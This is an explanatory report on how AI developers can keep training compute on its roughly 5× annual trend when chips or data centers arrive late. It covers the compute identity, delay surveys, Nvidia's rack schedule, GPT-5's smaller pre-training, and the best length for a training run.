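# How AI developers keep training compute growing when chips and data centers arrive late

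## What determines training compute, and how can a delay be measured against its growth?

AI developers train a large model by feeding enormous amounts of data through a neural network and, after each batch, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) so that its predictions improve a little. The whole process is called a training run. For the largest models, a run takes months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

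These chips are accelerators, processors that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases of models, chips and data centers.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

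Developers also need their chips for experiments and inference. In experiments, researchers try out designs, data and training methods before the final training run, which produces the released model. Inference means running the released model for users. Epoch AI worked out from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025 the company used about half of its compute for inference and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

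Training compute normally excludes experiments. The EU's AI Act uses amounts of training compute as legal thresholds, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define what counts. They exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute for exploratory research. They include compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. Under this definition, a developer can increase its training compute without new chips by canceling experiments and using their chips for its final training run.

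### The compute identity

Training compute is the product of four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × run length**

The European Commission gives this formula in its guidelines, and Epoch AI uses the same one when it has to estimate a model's training compute from the hardware.

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can theoretically do. Using half as many bits for each number roughly doubles this speed. An Nvidia H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

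No training run sustains its chips' peak speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or over the network. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run actually uses. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. When no figure is reported, researchers often assume one near the middle of that range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, assumes 40% when it estimates the size of a cluster from the training compute of a model.

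Fleets mix many kinds of chips, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's GB200 about 2.5, so 100,000 H100e could be 100,000 H100s, some 150,000 Trainium2s or 40,000 GB200s. By this count, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The unit combines the first two terms of the identity but leaves out utilization, which may well differ between chips with the same peak speed.

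An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so a training run on 100,000 of them peaks at about 10²⁰. At 40% utilization, the chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that adds up to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4's training required.

In the same example, each margin, meaning a way to get more training compute without the late hardware, changes one or more terms of the identity. Training for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the last term, training time, and so doubles the total. Renting chips, taking them from inference and experiments, or connecting a second data center raises the first term, the number of chips, though utilization may drop if the link between data centers is slow. Adding older chips raises the number of chips but lowers their average speed. If the developer adds 100,000 chips that are a third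 as fast as an H100, the total rises by a third, to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provided that utilization holds. Better software can raise utilization, but a run that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way, because utilization cannot exceed 100%.

When hardware arrives in the middle of a run, the Commission's rule is to apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. A second batch of 100,000 H100s that joins on day 50 therefore increases the run's total compute by half.

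### The compute trend and its parts

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The rest of the analysis measures delays against this trend.

The estimated growth rate of training compute has been fairly stable. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the ten largest language models at any given time grew 5.0× a year after mid-2020, though with a wide interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. As a check, its researchers projected forward from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4's release. They got 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4× a year and 3 × 10²⁵ at 5×, and their estimate for GPT-4 itself was 2 × 10²⁵.

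Growth has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for the period since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | about 40% |
| Run length | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | about 27% |

The shares compare logarithms because growth rates multiply. The three rates multiply to only 3.6× a year, while training compute grew about 4.2× a year over the same period. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since not every model has a figure for every component. Utilization may have contributed another 1.1× a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. All of these figures start in 2018, so they don't exactly break down the 5× growth rate since 2020. They still show that about two thirds of the growth has depended on hardware, which can arrive late.

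Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), currently holds the record, with an estimated 1.5 million H100e. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5× a year since 2024. For the largest training runs to keep growing at 5× a year, they have to last longer, use a rising share of the world's chips, or both.

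A developer can fall below the compute trend and still release the strongest model of its time, because the trend follows the models with the most training compute, and those are not always the best ones. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's finding that extra post-training (the stage that follows the main pass through the data) brought more improvement for the money.

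### Converting months into multiples

Suppose that a developer plans to stay on the trend and everything it needs comes *d* months late. On any given day it can then do only the run that it should have been able to do *d* months earlier. Its training compute falls short of the trend by a factor of

**5^(d/12)**

That is 1.5× for a delay of three months, 2.2× for six and 5× for a full year.

The same relation works in the other direction. A margin that multiplies training compute by *k* makes up for

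**12 × ln k / ln 5 months**

of delay, and this number of months is its slack. Doubling training compute gives 5.2 months of slack, and a factor of ten gives 17. Both formulas and the figures in the table below are original calculations from Epoch AI's growth rate, not estimates that Epoch AI has published as measures of delay. The outer columns use the ends of its 90% interval.

| Training compute multiplied by | Slack if the trend is 4× a year | Slack at 5× | Slack at 6× |
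|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 months | 0.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |

Uncertainty about the trend changes the delay that a doubling of chips can cover by less than a month either way. The table shows that the number of spare chips needed rises quickly as the delay gets longer. A developer that starts with 100,000 chips needs another 100,000 to cover the first 5.2 months of delay and 200,000 more to cover the next 5.2.

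The months of slack from different margins can be added when the margins act on different terms. If a developer runs 1.5× as long on twice as many chips, the total rises 3×, and the slack is 3.0 plus 5.2 months, or 8.2. When margins act on the same term, adding their months overstates the slack. If a developer rents half as many chips as it already has and moves the same number over from inference, it has 2× the chips, not 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25×. This gives it 5.2 months of slack, while adding the months would give 6.0.

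A shortfall can also be measured against trend growth when only part of the hardware is late. If half of the chips for a run are missing, the run has half the planned compute whether those chips are three weeks or a year late, and the shortfall equals 5.2 months of trend growth. A margin raises training compute only once, so if the next generation of hardware slips by a further three months, the developer has to find another 1.5× on top of what it is already using.

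The factor 5^(d/12) assumes that all growth in training compute stops for *d* months, but developers can still train for longer when hardware is late. Longer runs have contributed about 1.4× a year to the trend since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Hardware and its utilization account for the remaining growth of roughly 3.6× a year, so a six-month hardware delay leaves a shortfall of 1.9× instead of 2.2× if run lengths keep growing on trend. Either figure is defensible. Using the larger one means counting every extension of a run as slack, including the part that would have happened anyway, while using the smaller one means counting only the extra. The estimates that follow use the larger figure because it is simpler.

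All of these measures concern compute rather than what models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries the harder task of converting slower compute growth into delays in AI ability milestones. It assumes that growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete stays in a fixed ratio to growth in compute. Calculating slack requires no assumption about how compute affects ability, so slack can't be used to predict how much worse a model will be if its developer runs out of it.

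### Late chips and late sites

A delay here means how much later hardware arrives than the developer planned. Some waiting is normal. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet assumes that a chip starts work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it. Large sites take far longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use. A site that takes two years is on time if the developer planned for two years. Many of the largest sites also open in stages, so one building may be late while another is already running.

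A chip delay means that the accelerators, or the server racks that hold them, arrive late, though the building may already have its power and cooling ready. A site delay means that the building, the power supply or the grid connection is late, which can leave chips in a warehouse for lack of electricity.

A six-month delay in either chips or sites leaves the same 2.2× shortfall, but the developer's options differ. If chips are late, the developer has power and floor space that other chips could use. During a site delay, it may have new chips but nowhere to plug them in, so buying or borrowing more helps only if they come with a powered site.

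## How late have chips and data centers been, and did training compute keep growing?

Early in 2026, one data firm estimated that about 40% of the year's new data centers would open late, and another estimated 30–50%. A third firm objected that such figures mostly reflect projects nobody should have expected to open in 2026. The dispute matters for training compute because the largest training runs use only a handful of sites, where delays may differ from even an accurate average across all large data centers.

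### Surveys of late sites

Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, tracked 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts (MW) announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts (GW), were due to open in 2026. Up to 11 GW of that showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, and large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would probably not open that year. The unstarted 11 GW is almost 70% of the 16 GW, so even this estimate assumes that builders finish a good part of it unusually fast.

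Delays in 2025 gave some support to the forecast. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late and another 10% quietly changed their dates. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline, told Latitude Media that developers had planned those projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labor and equipment, so the 2026 group would probably do worse. She also said that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. Sightline had found only nine cancellations.

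SynMax, a firm that analyzes satellite images, judged that about 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 would probably be more than three months late. Its analysts check images for cleared land and foundations, then compare what they see with permits, public statements and interviews. The Financial Times published the finding, and Tom's Hardware summarized it in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. For example, Oracle is developing a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, that was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought that building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. A 1.2 GW site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, had one building under way.

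OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which is developing the Milam site, all denied that they were behind schedule. Their published replies gave no dates, so it is hard to tell which schedule they meant. But construction executives reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. The problem persisted in September, when Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, wrote that shortages and local opposition threatened even projects backed by big technology companies.

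### Which projects belong in the count?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity, thinks the alarm comes from bad samples. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly criticize Sightline. They argue that its list gives too much weight to large, speculative projects from inexperienced developers, and that many of these projects lacked financing, equipment orders or a grid connection. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for sites that the biggest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that others build and lease out.

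Sightline counted almost 6 GW of new data center capacity worldwide in 2025, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports about 11 GW in the United States alone. Sightline's list must miss a lot, perhaps because it leaves out anything announced before 2024. SynMax also found that developers had at some point given 2026 as the opening date for nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, and that about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, were still likely to open that year. Most of the capacity that companies announce for a given year seems never to have had much chance of opening that year.

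Once construction starts, data centers are now built faster than before. SynMax studied 138 projects due in 2025 and found that the median build took five months less than older planning models assume. In SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (June 2026), several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, while about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027. SynMax's figure of 10 GW for 2026 would still mean that US additions stopped growing after 2025, at least when measured in power. Computing capacity could grow anyway, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

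SemiAnalysis's steady forecast doesn't show that AI developers got their data centers on time, however. A forecaster that never believed a company's schedule has nothing to revise when the company misses it. The developer that planned a training run around that schedule is late all the same, and this is the kind of delay that slack has to cover. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves describe several such cases:

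- **Nebius, New Jersey.** The builder, DataOne, promised 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year. About 25 MW was running in mid-December, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, four or five months late.
- **Core Scientific, Denton, Texas.** The company planned to begin handing over capacity to the cloud provider CoreWeave in the first half of 2025, then moved its target to the end of the year. It blamed permits, weather and changes to the site's design after Nvidia reworked its GB200 systems, so here a chip problem contributed to a site delay.
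- **Oracle and STACK, New Mexico.** In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver this campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 because the site needs a new gas pipeline, and federal regulators have opened a full review of its route.

If a developer depended on a single site, the New Jersey delay would leave its training compute below the trend by a factor of 1.7 to 2, using the formula 5^(d/12), where d is the delay in months. The New Mexico delay, at 18 months or more, would leave it below by a factor of at least 11. But developers spread their plans over many sites, and a typical delay is probably closer to SynMax's three-month threshold (a factor of 1.5) than to the New Mexico delay. The surveys do not give an average delay, which would be the most useful number.

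### How long the largest sites take

Epoch AI puts the typical build time for the biggest AI campuses, a small and unusual group, at 2.1 years to reach one gigawatt. It measures from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to when the whole facility's power reaches 1 GW, even if the campus is still growing. It also estimates when the first building starts operating. Unless there is better evidence, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

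These dates are approximate because permits appear irregularly, clouds hide sites from satellites, and companies disagree about what "operational" means. Epoch AI often infers a site's power from its cooling equipment, and the equipment's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model estimates. Some build times also include future milestones. The shortest, 12 months for Colossus 2, was xAI's own projection in late 2025.

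A three-month delay on a two-year build is an overrun of about 12%, which seems unremarkable for construction on this scale. Schedules sometimes move earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projected a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Smaller sites can be built much faster. xAI finished the first stage of its original Colossus in 122 days.

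The highest power capacity for computing equipment at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3× a year, mostly because chips have improved. This growth will probably pause next. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a post collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

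### Late racks and available chips

The most serious chip delay reported in 2026 is to Kyber, a new Nvidia rack that connects 144 GPUs closely enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nvidia had planned to sell Rubin Ultra, a GPU generation due in 2027, in this rack. On July 6 SemiAnalysis posted that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributes the delay to trouble with the midplane, a large circuit board at the center of the rack.

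*SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a longer account by 龙 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, explains why the board is so difficult. GPU trays plug into one side and network switch trays into the other, replacing more than 20,000 copper cables. To carry that many fast signals, the board has 78 layers, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together. Nvidia's fallback was to place two of its existing Oberon racks back to back, but SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia dropped the plan after cloud companies objected to its odd design and maintenance needs.

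Nvidia denied the report (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Its statement that "our roadmap is intact" could mean that Kyber will arrive in 2027, or that the Rubin Ultra chip will arrive that year in some other rack. Nine days after the posts, chief executive Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, the generation before Rubin Ultra, but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The delay is plausible but so far unconfirmed.

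Even if SemiAnalysis is right, a year's delay to Kyber would set developers back by much less than a year of growth in training compute. A GPU has the same peak speed in a Kyber rack as in an Oberon rack. Kyber adds fast communication among more GPUs, which mainly helps utilization. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling many more Oberon racks. It also reported that Nvidia had canceled the larger version of Rubin Ultra and kept one with about half the performance. This might matter more than the Kyber delay, because buyers would need about twice as many to get the same compute. All of this hardware was due in 2027, so it cannot have held up a training run in 2026.

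Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72, the 72-GPU rack developers had been waiting for, had shipped. Its data center revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, and that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its prices for the next financial year.

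Google's supply grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. That one quarter's shipments exceed the total computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also found that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, so there is no sign of a general slowdown in chip supply, though demand still exceeds it.

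### The largest training runs

Training compute also kept growing, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

The one later estimate is much weaker. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP for two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter assumed that a leading company had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025 and used 300 MW of it for one training run. That is enough power for roughly 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s, and either set would have a total peak of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second using 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilization would give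 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about half as much with 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI checked GPT-4 against projections from GPT-3 at two growth rates. The table extends that check to later models, and the projections for those models are this report's own calculations at the same two rates.

| Model | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 plus 4× a year | GPT-3 plus 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
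| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ (commenter's guess) | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The record-holders have grown by roughly 4× a year rather than 5×. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's trend, which follows the top five models at any time, because those can grow at a different rate from the single largest. But saying that "training compute stayed on trend" overstates the growth of the very largest runs. Grok 4 used about half the training compute that 5× annual growth from GPT-3 would have given, a gap equal to about five or six months of growth. Late hardware may or may not have contributed to that gap.

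If the guess about Mythos is right, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP came earlier than Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, had expected. In 2025 he predicted that there would be none until 2027, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

GPT-5 was very likely the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor, so it is the obvious case to examine for signs of a hardware shortage. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5.

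According to Epoch AI, developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the main pass through the data, as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, made additional post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could replace one that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

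OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many experiments and specially made data, and experiments on a large model are slow and expensive. Anthropic's models were already better at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 for well over a year. So OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up post-training as far as it could in the time available.

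Transformer puts more weight on hardware. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. In You's words, tying up half of the company's GPUs would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments. This explains well why GPT-5 wasn't *many times larger* than GPT-4.5, but not why it was smaller, because OpenAI had already found enough chips to train GPT-4.5 and its supply was growing. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

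It seems fair to call this a choice about how to divide scarce chips, since neither account gives late chips or data centers as the reason. GPT-5 was not unusual. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5× a year would have given a factor of 56. Developers had found a way to improve models with less compute, but someone who looked only at the best models might have mistaken the slow growth for the start of a severe hardware shortage.

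Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon stop being a small part of the total, after which further growth would again require larger training budgets.

### What the record can reveal about delays

The record of training compute gives only a rough indication of whether hardware arrived late, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used and Epoch AI counts only models whose compute it can estimate. Grok 4 may be the largest known run only because the companies behind later, larger runs said less about them.

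Many estimates of training compute also start from hardware. The Mythos estimate is an extreme case, because it multiplies the capacity Anthropic probably had by an assumed share of that capacity and an assumed run length. Because such an estimate is calculated from hardware capacity, it can't be used to test whether training compute kept growing when hardware was late.

A short delay is also hard to detect in a trend this long. Suppose training compute had grown by 5× a year from mid-2020 and then fallen six months behind by the end of 2026, a shortfall of 2.2×. The average growth rate over the whole period would drop only from 5× to 4.4× a year, which is inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The delay would have to reach about a year to push the average out of that range. Most of the models in the data also came out before the delays of 2026, which would mainly affect models released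 in late 2026 and 2027.

Even steady growth in training compute would have two possible explanations. Developers may have made up for late hardware with longer runs, older chips or rented capacity, or they may have had enough spare hardware that the delays didn't affect their largest runs.

There is good evidence of spare capacity. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that rate, around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP per month, it could have trained Grok 4 in about five weeks. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Under these conditions, a new site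 could open months late without affecting the largest run.

Substitution is harder to establish. It could show up in the terms of the compute identity, for instance as longer training runs when chips were scarce. But run lengths had already been growing for years, so a long run in 2026 is weak evidence that a developer was making up for late hardware. A known case of a developer changing its plans because of a delay would be better evidence, though companies seldom publish those.

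The spare capacity is also shrinking relative to the trend. Colossus 2 could deliver about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if all of its 1.5 million H100e worked on one run at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. This is ten times Grok 4's training compute, and almost exactly what the largest run would use in December 2026 if training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4. By January 2028, the same growth would require 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hyperion, if it opens on time, could deliver less than half of that in 100 days.

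## How much can a longer training run make up?

Run length is the only term of the compute identity that a developer can raise without more chips. Doubling it gives 5.2 months of slack. The largest runs of known length took only about three months, so there seems to be plenty of room to extend them. But a longer run has to start earlier or finish later. Starting earlier means using older algorithms and perhaps older chips, and finishing later means the compute trend is higher by the time the model comes out.

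### The best length for a fixed deadline

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out how early a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date should buy its chips and start training. If the developer waits, it gets faster chips for the same money but has less time to use them.

Suppose that chip speed per dollar grows exponentially at rate *g* and that the run starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T*. The compute that each dollar buys is then proportional to

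**e^(gS) × (T − S)**

The first factor grows while the developer waits, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so

**best run length = 1/g**

Here *g* is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the growth per year. Better algorithms enter the formula in the same way as better chips, because an algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the compute is worth as much as chips that are three times as fast. The two rates simply add up. In 2025 Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at 3× a year and the growth of chip performance per dollar at 1.35×, which gives

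**1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months**

with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A four-month training run that starts a month earlier gains 25% in training time but loses about 11% because its chips and algorithms are a month older. A 12-month run gains only 8% from the same head start and still loses about 11%. The gain and loss are equal for a run of 8.6 months.

The result changes little when a run is somewhat shorter or longer than 8.6 months, although this figure is often called a limit. By the same formula, a run of 6 or 12 months gets about 94% of the best possible result for its budget, and a three-month run gets 67%. Most of the benefit of a longer run therefore comes well before 8.6 months, at least when better algorithms count as much as more compute.

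### Why the estimate fell from 15 months to under nine

The 2022 estimate was 14.6 months, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that chip performance per dollar grew 1.32× a year, close to the later figure, but that algorithms improved only 1.72× a year. They took the algorithm rate from a study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold improvement over seven years. They called it the biggest uncertainty in their analysis and suspected it was too low for language models. Replacing 1.72× with 3× shortens the best run length to 8.7 months, and using the newer hardware figure as well shortens it to 8.6.

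Newer estimates of both rates would shorten the best run length further. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which would make the best length 8.0 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms, including post-training, improve about 3.5× a year, though part of that estimate is based on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10×, the best run would last 4.6 months.

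But that guess probably overstates how much a developer loses by starting early, because it covers everything that reduces the compute needed for a given ability, including better training data and post-training. A developer can switch to better data halfway through a run, and it does the post-training after the main pass. Only improvements that have to be in place on the first day belong in *g*. If algorithms improve 3× a year and a run can pick up half of this progress (on a log scale) while it is under way, the best length rises to 14 months. Epoch AI's interval of 6 to 14 months still looks reasonable, but nobody knows the rate well enough to narrow it much.

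### Adding chips and changing the design mid-run

The simple formula also assumes the developer buys all its chips at the start. In practice, a developer can pause a run, save the model's parameters and the training algorithm's internal state, and continue on other hardware. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes two small academic models whose training moved to faster GPUs partway through because time was short. Each model needed 400 GPU-hours or less, so they are weak evidence about a run on 100,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips to large runs "with engineering effort".

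AI budgets grow quickly, so a developer that can buy chips only once has a strong reason to wait for a larger budget. At the 2022 rates, its best run lasts just 6.5 months. If it can add chips during the run, it can spend new money without delaying the start. Epoch AI therefore left growing budgets out of its 2025 estimate.

A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026 suggests that this was too generous. It allows the developer to add chips but not to change algorithms after the start. With *a*, *h* and *b* for the growth rates of algorithms, hardware and budgets, the best length *L* solves

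**(1 + a/(b + h)) × hL + ab/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1**

With the 2022 rates, the equation for a fleet that grows during the run puts the longest worthwhile run at 10.2 months instead of 14.6. Most of the compute on a growing fleet comes near the end of the run, so starting earlier adds a few months on a small fleet but means the whole run uses older algorithms. With Epoch AI's 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, the same equation gives about 6.5 months rather than 8.6. The result is similar whether budgets grow 2.8× a year, as in the 2022 analysis, or 3.5×, the current growth of training costs. So 8.6 months is probably too long for a developer whose chips arrive on schedule. If all of a developer's new chips are late, its fleet isn't growing and the simpler formula fits better.

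Developers can also revise the algorithms of a model that is already training. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training lasted 296 days, the longest run in Epoch AI's list of run lengths, and engineers changed the design many times during the run. They then trained a new system from scratch with the final design. With 20% as much training, the new system won 98% of its games against the old one. In that case, continuing the old run captured very little of the progress in algorithms. One game-playing system from 2019 is weak evidence about today's language models, but it is a reason not to assume that a long run can get the full benefit of new algorithms.

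### How long the largest runs last

The largest language models took much longer to train in 2023 than in 2020. These are some of the run lengths in Epoch AI's list:

| Model | Published | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 |
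| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.4× annual growth in run length on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. If this growth continues, the largest runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses a limit of one year, which it estimates runs will reach around 2029.

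The runs in the table make May 2027 look early. All of the growth happened before GPT-4, and for the next two years the length stayed near three months. Following the trend backward from 8.6 months in May 2027 gives about four months for February 2025, but Grok 3 had taken three. The trend also gives about seven and a half months for December 2026, which nobody outside the companies can check. The table includes none of the leading models of 2026. Its newest run, LG's EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, lasted 133 days but used less than 1% of Grok 3's training compute. Either the largest runs have more than doubled in length since Grok 3, or the trend has flattened and developers have more room to lengthen runs than it implies.

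When run lengths stop growing, training compute will grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless something else speeds up. Epoch AI also estimated this more directly by calculating how much compute each model's hardware could have delivered in a run of exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3× to 4.3×. The drop from 5× to 3.6×, a factor of 1.4, would put developers another 2.5 months behind the old trend each year, even if all their hardware arrived on time.

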